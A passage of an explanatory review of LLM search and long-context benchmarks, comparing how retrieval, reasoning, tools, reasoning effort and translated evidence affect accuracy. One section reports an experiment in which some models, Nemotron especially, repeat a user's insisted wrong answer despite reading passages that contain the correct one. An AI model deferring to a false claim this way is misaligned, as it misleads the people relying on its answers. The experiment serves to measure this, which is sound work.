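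Scores are highest when the model receives only the documents it needs, partly because this makes the test easier. In the bread example, the three documents include only one publication, so a model asked for a publication's title can give it without checking who works in West Bengal. Min and colleagues found the same shortcut in HotpotQA questions with weak distractors, and here there are no distractors.

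An experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggests that the shortcut is common. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 87.5% when given all the evidence documents for each question, and 87.4% when given only those from which a reader could derive the answer, about half as many. The researchers take this to mean that the extra documents did not distract the model, but it also means that the documents supporting the other clues added almost nothing to its score. Some documents in the smaller set may cover several clues at once, but a model that was joining clues across all the evidence should have lost more than a tenth of a point.

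### Whether word matching is enough

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them. Stronger models write better queries, so a weaker retriever may be enough for them. *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) tested this by giving recent models only BM25 for retrieval.

BM25's two main settings control how much each repetition of a query word adds to a document's score and how heavily long documents are marked down. The usual values suit short passages, but documents in BrowseComp-Plus can run to many thousands of words. On a sample of 100 questions, changing both settings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. The sample came from BrowseComp-Plus, so the new settings may fit its documents better than they would fit others.

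The Pi-Serini agent has three tools. The first runs a search, stores up to 1,000 ranked documents and shows excerpts from the top five. The second shows more of the stored list, and the third opens a document. With these tools and BM25, GPT-5 reached 74.6% and GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. In Chen and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 had scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense retriever. Those are the scores after Hsu and colleagues re-graded the runs with their own judge model, which alone added two to three points to the published scores.

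These results show that poor settings made BM25 look worse than it is. They don't show that BM25 is as good as a dense retriever, because Hsu and colleagues never ran a dense retriever with their three tools, and the earlier dense-retriever runs had no tool for opening documents. GPT-5 saw almost the same share of the evidence documents with Pi-Serini (62.7%) as in the earlier BM25 runs (61.7%), with about half as many searches, so its 16-point gain can't come mainly from seeing more of the right documents. Reading whole documents is a likelier cause.

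One headline figure, GPT-5.5's "surfaced" evidence recall of 94.7%, counts every evidence document anywhere in the stored lists, including those the model never looked at. Recall was 73.6% for documents that appeared in excerpts and 58.9% for documents the model opened or cited. In a test with GPT-5.4, lengthening the stored list from 5 documents to 1,000 raised surfaced recall from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the model saw never exceeded 74.7%.

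When only the retriever changes, dense retrieval does better than BM25. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1% with BM25 and 64.7% with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But the same model scored 71.4% with Pi-Serini's tuned BM25, so its score with BM25 can be 45% or 71% depending on the settings, the tools and, to a small extent, the judge.

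Scores for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch model vary even more on the same 830 questions. It scored 39.6% in the tests by Lu and colleagues and 52.2% in those by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, both with the same dense retriever. *CORE* reports 62.6% with a different dense retriever, and 80.1% in November 2026 after adding finer-grained ranking and a system for managing what stays in the model's context. In the tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 38% of the model's runs ended without an answer, mostly after it filled its context window, so part of its low score there was not due to trouble finding evidence.

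### More reasoning, more searching

So far, the questions seem easy once an agent has the evidence, and the difficulty seems to lie in retrieval. Chen and colleagues' next experiment complicates that conclusion. They varied the setting that controls how much OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason before they act, while keeping the model, the dense retriever and the documents the same.

| gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Searches per question |
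|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.4% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| Medium | 29.9% | 41.3% | 13.6 |
| High | 34.6% | 49.3% | 23.9 |

Most of the low-effort model's errors came from missing evidence, as a supplied-evidence test would have shown. But the model found nearly three times as much of the evidence with the same search engine when it reasoned more. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 36.0%.

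There is a good case that the gap is still about retrieval, because agents rarely succeed without the right documents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared six agents on the 366 questions where only some had retrieved a document containing the answer. The agents that had one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Extra reasoning effort also doesn't seem to make gpt-oss-20B better at using what it finds. Between low and high effort, its recall rose by 32 points and its accuracy by 21, so accuracy per point of recall fell slightly. This comparison is rough, because recall averages over documents and accuracy over questions, but it suggests that the extra reasoning went into finding evidence rather than combining it.

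The same results can also be read as evidence of reasoning. The search engine didn't change, so the higher recall must come from something the model did. High effort with BM25 (21.1%) even beat low effort with the dense retriever (13.4%). Models also differ widely in how much they find with the same retriever. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave all six agents one retriever, the share of answer-bearing documents the agents found ranged from 52.0% for gpt-oss-120B to 78.7% for GLM 5.1. The researchers conclude that the difference must come from the queries.

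Two tests by Pagadala and colleagues, which used different set-ups, together suggest that step-by-step search does better because the model adapts to results, as the wide definition of reasoning requires. In the first, a Qwen3.5 agent that searched step by step found 50.4% of the answer-bearing documents, while taking the same number of pages from a search on the original question found 37.1%. In the second, six models wrote several queries at once without seeing any results, and these queries found 7 to 13 points less than the original question did.

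An agent's reasoning can even be given directly to the search engine. *AgentIR* (2026) describes a retriever that reads the agent's notes along with its query. The query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric" is hard to interpret on its own, but the notes show that the agent is looking for a composer who made euphoric music in such a studio. Lu and colleagues tried a simpler version, attaching gpt-oss-20B's current notes to each query without retraining the retriever. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.1% with slightly fewer searches. It is hard to say whether to attribute that gain to the retriever or the model.

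A third explanation is persistence. At low effort the model searched about twice and saw at most ten documents, while the average question has six evidence documents scattered among 100,000, so much of the first jump in the table may come from searching longer. Going from medium to high effort raised the number of searches by 75% but the score by only 4.7 points. Across models, more searching didn't go with better results. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy of the six agents, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120B had the lowest, 38.0%, with 33. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents often search for a long time because they are failing. Neither team separated thinking from persistence, which would require limiting a high-effort model to two searches or making a low-effort model continue for 24.

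A search gap therefore shows that a run failed at search, but not whether the model or the retriever was at fault. With the dense retriever, GPT-4.1 scored 58 points below its supplied-evidence score. GPT-5 closed 35 points of that gap with the same retriever and the same excerpts. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5's greater knowledge, which can guide a search, but the retriever can't have imposed a fixed limit that explains most of the gap. The gain took no extra reasoning in the narrow sense of combining facts, since the facts were no harder to combine. If reasoning also includes deciding what to search for, it is a large part of what the benchmark measures, though some of the gain comes from persistence.

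These findings may also depend on question type. *Demystifying Deep Search* reports the opposite pattern on its hint-free questions, where models often failed even with enough evidence.

### Evidence in another language

Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate the evidence documents of BrowseComp-Plus into 11 languages, from French and Japanese to Wolof and Zulu, and left the questions and expected answers in English. In one version, all the evidence for a question is in a single language. In another, the documents are spread at random across the 11 languages and English. Bilingual experts rated 200 translations per language, and every average rating was above 4 out of 5.

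The table shows accuracy with the dense retriever and with the evidence supplied.

| Model | Evidence | Agent searches | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Original English | 32.9% | 90.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | One language per question | 11.9% | 77.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Mixed languages | 12.1% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Original English | 38.1% | 94.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | One language per question | 15.2% | 85.3% |
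| gpt-oss-120B | Mixed languages | 14.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Original English | 38.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One language per question | 18.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Mixed languages | 18.2% | 90.0% |

Supplying the evidence adds 55 to 75 points, so finding it is again the larger problem. But even when models are given the evidence, they score 3.9 to 12.8 points lower when it is translated. No retriever can recover that loss, which reflects how well a model reads the other language or connects it to an English question, and perhaps a few translation errors.

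One possible cause is having to switch between languages. To test this, Lu and colleagues also translated the instructions and questions, so that the two gpt-oss models worked in one language throughout. Both did worse, by 5.9 and 5.4 points, so the models evidently follow English instructions better, even when everything else is in another language.

Results for individual languages separate the difficulty of finding evidence from the difficulty of reading it more clearly than the averages do. With the evidence in Yoruba, Qwen3.6 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly when Lu and colleagues supplied the evidence and 7.3% when it had to search. With the evidence in Japanese, it scored 73.9% and 4.3%. The model had trouble only with finding the Yoruba evidence, but it also had trouble reading the Japanese evidence. Each language has only 69 or 70 questions, so differences of a few points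 mean little, but these differences are much larger.

The search penalty is probably larger here than it would be in practice. The distractors stayed in English, like the questions, so an English query matches them more easily than the correct documents, which were translated. In a real Japanese archive, most distractors would also be in Japanese.

With translated evidence, gpt-oss-20B scored 15.2% at high effort, making about 29 searches per question. With the original documents, it got the same score at low effort with two searches. Better queries and more searches can make up for a weak retriever only if the retriever can match the right documents at all.

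### A wrong answer already in the conversation

A supplied-evidence test removes planning and irrelevant results as well as the search, and it gives the model a short, tidy prompt. In the runs by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, search excerpts made up 66–85% of the agents' context, and most of the searches found no new evidence. An agent also carries its earlier guesses through the run, and some of them are wrong. Pagadala and colleagues measured the effect of one such guess while keeping the evidence the same.

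They asked four open-weight models all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents and kept the questions each model got wrong, 709 distinct questions across the four models. They then asked each question again without search tools, varying the passages in the prompt from none, through text on the topic without the answer, to about 3,000 words that included the answer. In some runs, the conversation already contained the model's own wrong answer as a hedged guess, a confident statement, or a claim the user insisted on. This made 26,665 conditions.

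When the passages contained the answer and there was no earlier guess, Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss-120B each answered about 94–97% of questions correctly, and Nemotron answered 73.2% correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when the same passages followed a wrong answer.

| Model | Questions | Confident wrong answer from the assistant | User insists on the wrong answer |
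|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma | 542 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 493 | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| Nemotron | 523 | 16.1 | 32.9 |

Search can't explain any of these losses, because each model read identical passages in both conditions. The effect varied widely by model. When the user insisted, Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 49.1% of its responses. gpt-oss-120B mostly resisted, and when it lost a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so declining may partly be a reasonable reply. A supplied-evidence score from a clean prompt is a fair guide to how Qwen3.5 and Gemma handle an earlier mistake, but not to how Nemotron does.

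The passages in this test always contained the words of the answer, but not necessarily all the evidence needed to reach it. Like Chen and colleagues' supplied-evidence test, this test therefore doesn't show that the models worked through several hops.

In their experiments with search tools, Pagadala and colleagues varied how easily the model could reach the evidence. In the first, on 100 questions, each search returned 20 results instead of five. The share of answer-bearing documents the agents found rose by 8.6 points, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. This fits the Pi-Serini result, in which a longer stored list hardly changed what the model saw.

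The later interventions used only 25 or 26 questions per model. The figures are gains in accuracy over unaided search.

| Intervention | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-bearing page placed first in the results | 22.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Decisive passage placed in the agent's instructions | 57.1 points | 26.0 points |

Nemotron's 10-point gain could be chance, since its margin of error includes zero. The other results suggest that ranking the right page first, which is the most a retriever can do, helps agents less than half as much as giving them the passage itself. After seeing the right page listed first, they opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs.

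The same experiment tests whether scores with supplied evidence carry over to runs with search. Given the decisive passages and no tools, both agents answered 89% of the trials correctly. When they had the same passages in their instructions and could also search, Qwen3.5 got 44 of 50 right, while Nemotron got 21 of 51, or 25 if the scorer had accepted answers in bold type. In most of Nemotron's failures (19 runs), it used up its search budget without answering.

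## Long documents read in one prompt

Putting a whole document in the prompt removes the search engine, but the model still has to find the right sentence among thousands of others, and no log records whether a wrong answer came from missing that sentence or misusing it. Researchers try to tell these failures apart. Some ask the same question about a short text and about that text padded with filler, since a model that fails only on the padded version can evidently do the reasoning. Others plant one fact in the text, ask about it directly, and then ask a question that requires an extra reasoning step from it. Still others have the model cite the lines that support its answer, then score those citations separately.

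### Needles

Greg Kamradt's 2023 needle-in-a-haystack test hides one sentence, the needle, at different depths in long, unrelated padding text and asks a question that the sentence answers. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle is easier to spot because it has nothing to do with the text around it. The question also usually repeats some of the needle's words, which makes the task easier still. By June 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, considered the plain version largely saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

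RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues released in 2024, adds tasks with more steps. In one, the model reads assignments such as "x1 = 100" and "x2 = x1" scattered through filler and must trace a value from one variable to the next. In another, it must find the most common words in a long list of random ones. The tracing task has several hops, but each line contains the next variable to look for, so a model can solve it with exact-match lookups. RULER no longer separates the best models either. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which ran GPT-5.4 on it, calls it "largely saturated" for frontier models.

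*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026), a newer needle test, scores finding and inferring separately. It uses versions of Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine* condensed to various lengths, with invented facts planted in them. Some questions need only a planted fact, and others need an inference from one. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 99.4% on the first kind and 93.6% on the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78.7% and 58.5%, but 68.0% and 48.0% at about 175,000 tokens, the longest text it accepts. The gap between its two scores stayed at about 20 points, as one would expect if longer texts made the model miss facts but didn't make the inferences harder.

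The wording of the instructions also affects scores. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make anything up, its score on copied facts fell from 89% to 72% at full length, because it declined to answer more often. Some apparent failures to find a sentence are therefore cases where the model declined to answer.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

A model can find most needles by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this help by using questions that share as few words as possible with the needle. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The text doesn't connect the two, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

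In *NoLiMa*, 11 models fell below half of their short-text score at 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Small models still struggle with long texts. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. The paper's method adjusts how a model encodes the positions of words, depending on the question, and it raised another small model's average from 28.5% to 46.1%. The method adds no knowledge, so at least part of the small models' trouble seems to be in finding the relevant sentence. In *UNREAL* (2026), filler passages that a retriever had picked as relevant lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages.

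Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asked stronger models two questions about each NoLiMa needle. One needle says that Stuart has been vegan for years. The direct question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the indirect one asks who cannot eat brandade, a dish of salted cod. They call these one-hop and two-hop questions, but each depends on only one sentence in the text, and the extra step in the two-hop question comes from general knowledge. The table gives correct answers out of 16 attempts, without citations, in texts of ten thousand and one million characters (somewhat more than 200,000 tokens).

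| Model | Direct, 10,000 | Direct, 1 million | Indirect, 10,000 | Indirect, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

With 16 attempts per cell, a difference of two or three means little, but some of the differences here are much larger. GLM-5.2 missed half of the direct questions in the long text, so it had trouble finding the sentence. Gemini 3 Flash missed five indirect questions in the short text and did no worse in the long one, so its difficulty was with the extra step.

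Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to classify. It found the vegan in a million characters when the question mentioned fish, and it correctly identified brandade when the text was short, but it got only six of 16 right when it had to do both. It probably doesn't connect the question to a sentence about a vegan unless it first works out what brandade contains. Finding the sentence then depends on reasoning, so no scoring rule will completely separate retrieval from reasoning in such cases.

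### Finding the evidence and still failing

A long prompt can also hurt a model's performance even when the model has found all the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and essays in between. In one run the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and in a separate run it had to solve the problem.

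Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly from 30,000-token prompts, about as many as in the short version, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower. On the easier task of adding up three of 50 listed variables, its accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96% with about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by 8%.

Performance still dropped when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, blocked the model from attending to the filler, or moved the evidence to just before the question. This suggests that distraction by the essays was not the only cause. In one example, the model had to find x3 given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces inserted, it repeated all three facts, worked out that x2 is 100, and then concluded that it could not answer because it did not have the value of x2.

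The recitation and the solution came from separate runs, so a model may be able to copy evidence on request and still neglect it while solving a problem. But that can't explain the x3 answer or the drop when the evidence was next to the question. The bigger reservation is that the two models with the steepest losses were small ones from 2023 and 2024. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost less than nine points on any task and Gemini improved at mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost more than half its accuracy on general knowledge, but its results need some caution because two of its four rows in the published table are identical to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.

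Larger models also become less reliable as the input grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found this in the 18 models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a search database, so it gains if customers distrust long prompts, but its finding agrees with that of Du and colleagues. Their simple remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from the recited text, which raised GPT-4o's RULER scores by up to 4%.

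This kind of loss makes a benchmark hard to interpret. The model has found the evidence and can do the reasoning in a short prompt, so neither retrieval nor reasoning alone explains the failure.

### Counting across the whole text

Oolong (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, November 2025) is the opposite of a needle test. Nearly every line matters, so finding one passage barely helps.

The synthetic half, Oolong-synth, uses ten existing collections of short texts that people have sorted into classes, such as text messages that are or are not spam. A prompt contains as many items as will fit, each with a date and a user number but no class. A 128,000-token prompt holds roughly 2,000 text messages. The questions ask how many items belong to a class, which class is most common for a certain user, or whether a class became more common after a given date. To answer, a model has to judge each item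 and keep count. Before building the prompts, Bertsch and colleagues removed items that two mid-range models both misjudged, so the individual judgements are easy.

For a numerical answer, the score is

0.75 ^ |true count − model's count|

so a model that is off by one gets 0.75, and one that is off by ten gets about 0.06. Rough estimates therefore earn almost nothing. Some other questions are more forgiving. A model that read only the first tenth of the messages could often name the most common class correctly.

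The other half, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show whose fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand. A single episode averages 55,000 tokens. Because the fans' counts are public, Bertsch and colleagues checked whether models had memorised them. In the best run, a model given the episode number but no transcript answered six of 100 questions correctly.

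These are Oolong-synth scores for models that read the text directly, without tools.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Oolong is not yet saturated. In September 2026, *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens, and the model got 64% right when it read the text directly. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Letting the model run code raises the score, since a program can do the counting. Oolong scores are also hard to interpret without the input length. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports 59.2% for GPT-5 on 199 questions with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. That is 13 points above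 the model's result at 128,000 tokens, probably because about half of the length groups are short.

Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct class next to every item to find out which step goes wrong. Four models improved by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the models were mostly failing at picking out the relevant items and counting them, which is a tedious form of composition.

Some of the decline at greater lengths has nothing to do with either skill. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%, largely because GPT-5.2 more often called the task impossible. Gemini 3 Pro ran out of reasoning tokens on 45% of the questions at that length and returned nothing. DeepSeek-R1 scores low even on short texts for a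 similar reason, as more than half of a sample of its transcripts contained no answer. Models could score higher by planning their effort better, even if they didn't read or count any better.

On Oolong-real, a GPT-5 search agent with a word-matching tool and at most five steps scored lower than GPT-5 reading the transcript directly. The gap was 16 points on one episode and 18 points on two.

### Following a trail of citations

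In RULER's tracing task, each line shows the model where to look next, but documents often don't. A lawyer tracing who controls a company may find five shareholders, four of which lead nowhere. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tests this kind of search with real scientific papers published since April 2026, too recently for the models to have learned about them in training.

The prompt lists papers with their references, hidden among unrelated text such as essays or code. The question names two papers and asks whether a trail of citations connects them, where each citation can be followed in either direction. Suppose paper A cites B, C also cites B, and C cites D. Then D is reachable from A, but a model has to notice that C cites B, which isn't in A's entry. Each connected group has 100 to 250 papers and many dead ends. Other versions of the question ask which of several papers is reachable,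 or how many are.

Accuracy falls as the trail gets longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the eight models, averaged 83–87% across the three question types on trails of up to 16 papers, but 59% on trails of 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% with eight papers to 54% with 32. On yes-or-no questions with 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time, so they did no better than guessing. Four of the eight models never got a counting question right.

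Prompt length mattered much less than trail length. As the prompt grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant. With at most 100 questions per setting, the test could have missed a moderate effect of prompt length, but the effect of longer trails was clear.

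One experiment suggests that the weaker models give up too early. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.6 Luna got 68% right and Qwen3.5-35B got 72%. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, that none of the papers is reachable, which was never correct. The scores fell to 14% and 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and both models wrote about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. When the options guaranteed that a trail existed, Luna and Qwen evidently kept looking until they found it, so they were able to follow a trail. They were worse at deciding when they had looked enough, which would count as search skill in a search agent.

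### Retrieval against reading

In the title of their October 2026 paper, Banerjee and colleagues make the strong claim that retrieval, not reading, holds models back on long documents. Their main evidence comes from MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles. Each of the 2,255 answerable questions has two to four gold facts in different articles. Banerjee and colleagues cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked the chunks for each question with a dense retriever.

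The retriever's first ten chunks contained at least one gold fact for 82% of the questions but all of the gold facts for only 19%. For questions that require an inference, they contained all of the gold facts only 8% of the time. A single search finds the passage that resembles the question and tends to miss the other passages needed to answer it.

Banerjee and colleagues then gave 50 of the questions to three models in two ways. In one, the model saw the first ten chunks. In the other, it saw every article containing a gold fact plus 20 other articles, about 58,000 tokens in all. The models had to cite the lines they used.

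| Model | Ten retrieved chunks | 200 retrieved chunks | Gold articles guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

The gap between ten chunks and the guaranteed articles is 26 to 34 points, and fetching more chunks closes most of it. A repeat with 200 questions and three open-weight models gave gaps of 13 to 36 points. Retrieval is therefore a large part of the problem for a system that searches once.

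The comparison has two serious limits, both of which Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. With only 50 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The retriever also had to search all 609 articles, while the reader was given the right ones and 20 others, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of finding the right articles.

A second experiment in the paper uses questions about scientific papers and gives the retriever and the reader the same 11 papers. On the 38 answerable questions, reading everything scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the best retrieval set-up on a scale from 0 to 1, a much smaller advantage. When the retriever had to search about 281 papers, putting each paper's title in front of its paragraphs before indexing raised the share of questions with complete evidence from 43.5% to 61.0%, and all five models tested gave better answers. This recovered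 roughly half of what retrieval had lost.

The 19% is also not a ceiling on accuracy. Ten chunks contained all the gold facts for 14 of the 50 questions (28%), yet GPT-5 answered 30 (60%) correctly, so at least 16 of its correct answers came without the complete evidence. Some of the marked facts may not have been necessary, and GPT-5 may have remembered some of the news or guessed. Comparison and timing questions, which make up 37 of the 50, are often easy to guess.

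The citation results support the same conclusion, since models rarely cited every gold line even when the prompt was guaranteed to contain the gold articles. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Questions | Cited every gold line | Correct among those | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 18 | 14 (78%) | 29 of 32 (91%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
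| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 37 of 45 (82%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 70 | 60 (86%) | 117 of 130 (90%) |

In all four cases, models were slightly less accurate on the questions where they gave complete citations, the opposite of what we would expect if complete citations showed that a model had found what it needed. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the missing citations as a failure of grounding, in which models reach the right answer but cite only part of the evidence. They may be right, but the pattern fits just as well if many of these questions don't need all their marked facts. A deletion test like that of Tao and colleagues would settle the question.

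Asking for citations is meant to explain a model's score, but it can also change that score. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82% and lowered gpt-oss-120B's from 75% to 54%.

The claim that reading is not the bottleneck rests partly on a third experiment, which used planted facts. For example, one planted fact is that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, and another is that the company is based in Mumbai. The question is which smart wearable a company based in Mumbai launched. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of such questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters.

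These results are weaker evidence of composition than they seem. There are only ten such pairs of facts, and Banerjee and colleagues made sure that no filler sentence resembled them. If no other line mentions a smart wearable, a model can answer "FitBand" without knowing where the company is, as in the HotpotQA questions with weak distractors. Most models made far more errors on the vegan and brandade questions, which are closer to real reading.

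Banerjee and colleagues made those questions a fairer test of reading by also planting the missing fact, that brandade contains fish, in the text. GPT-5 cited each of the two lines, one about the character and one about the food, at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the character line 64.6% of the time and the food line 21.4%, possibly because it already knew what brandade was. In another version, the text makes a false claim, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, and the right answer depends on accepting it. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, but gpt-oss-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. This version is a useful check because a model that answers from memory gets the questions wrong.

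### Telling lookup from composition

The tests differ mainly in what remains to be done once the model has found a relevant line.

| Test | What the model has to find | What it has to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | One sentence that shares words with the question | Copy it |
| RULER's variable tracing | A chain of lines, each naming the next | Very little |
| NoLiMa | One sentence that shares no words with the question | Use general knowledge, often before it can recognise the sentence |
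| GraphNIAH | Many entries, each by its exact title | Choose between branches, remember which are exhausted, decide when to stop |
| Oolong-synth | Almost every line | Classify, select and count |

Needle tests, RULER's tracing task, and planted pairs such as FitBand mostly test lookup. Oolong requires composition, though many people would call that kind of composition bookkeeping. GraphNIAH requires little composition in the narrow sense, but it is the purest reasoning test of the five under the wide definition, which includes choosing each step based on earlier ones. NoLiMa tests lookup, but a model can fail it by missing an inference.

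A few extra runs would show whether a benchmark that publishes a single accuracy figure mainly tests reasoning or retrieval. The first run supplies the evidence in a short prompt, so any remaining errors come from composition or missing knowledge. The second adds filler to the same prompt, which shows how much accuracy drops because the model has to find the evidence and because the prompt is longer. The third has the model recite the evidence before it answers. This helps to separate those two causes, since a model that recites the evidence correctly and still fails did find it. The last keeps the length fixed and adds reasoning steps. GraphNIAH can vary filler and steps separately, and its scores changed much more with steps than with filler. In Oolong, a longer prompt also contains more items to count, so its falling scores can't show how much harm length does by itself.

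Tests on real documents are the hardest to classify as measuring reasoning or retrieval. *LongHarness Bench* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62% on 50 LongBench v2 questions when it read the documents directly, and between 60% and 68% with four different sets of tools. Scores that close don't show whether the model is missing passages or misjudging them. The deletion tests by Tao and colleagues were more informative, since most correct answers stayed correct after a fifth of the text was deleted at random.

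## Giving the model other tools or training it to search

A model scores higher on the counting benchmark Oolong when it can run code. The tool may have removed an obstacle that had little to do with reasoning, which would make the higher score fairer. Or keeping the tally may have been part of what the benchmark tested, and now a program does it. The same ambiguity arises when an agent gets a terminal instead of a search engine, and when developers train a model to search before testing it.

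To help tell these readings apart, researchers run the same models on the same questions with different tools and compare the models' rankings as well as their scores. Suppose models A, B and C score 60, 50 and 40 with a search engine. If they score 75, 65 and 55 with a terminal, the terminal probably removed an obstacle that held all three back equally. If they score 62, 72 and 41, then B has some ability that helps with a terminal but didn't help with a search engine, so the two sets of scores measure partly different things.

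The kinds of error need checking too, since models can keep the same ranking while failing for new reasons. An unchanged ranking is weak evidence anyway, because a model that is better at one thing is usually better at others. Small differences can also reverse by chance, so two models five points apart on 100 questions can easily swap places.

### Models that change places

In a small test on multi-hop questions, *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared an instruction-tuned model with a counterpart specialised in code. When the system searched once and answered from the results, the two models scored about the same: 28.9% and 29.1% exact matches on HotpotQA, and 18.9% and 18.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

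PyRAG turns each question into a short Python program. For "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?", the program searches for each man separately, stores the two birth dates and compares them. With PyRAG, the code model led by 1.8 points on HotpotQA, 6.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.0 on Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions. The code model writes the program and an instruction-following model reads the passages, so the lead reflects better planning rather than better reading.

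PyRAG beat the single search by 14.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but about half of that gain disappeared when the instruction-tuned model wrote the programs. The other half came from splitting the question into stored steps, which helped both models. So the tool removed an obstacle, but it also made scores depend on programming skill, which nobody designed the questions to test. Retrieval was still the largest problem. Shi and colleagues sorted 100 wrong HotpotQA answers by hand and found that the retriever had missed the evidence in about half of them, while only about 5% were program errors.

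Rankings change much more outside question answering. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows how many tasks two of the models solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
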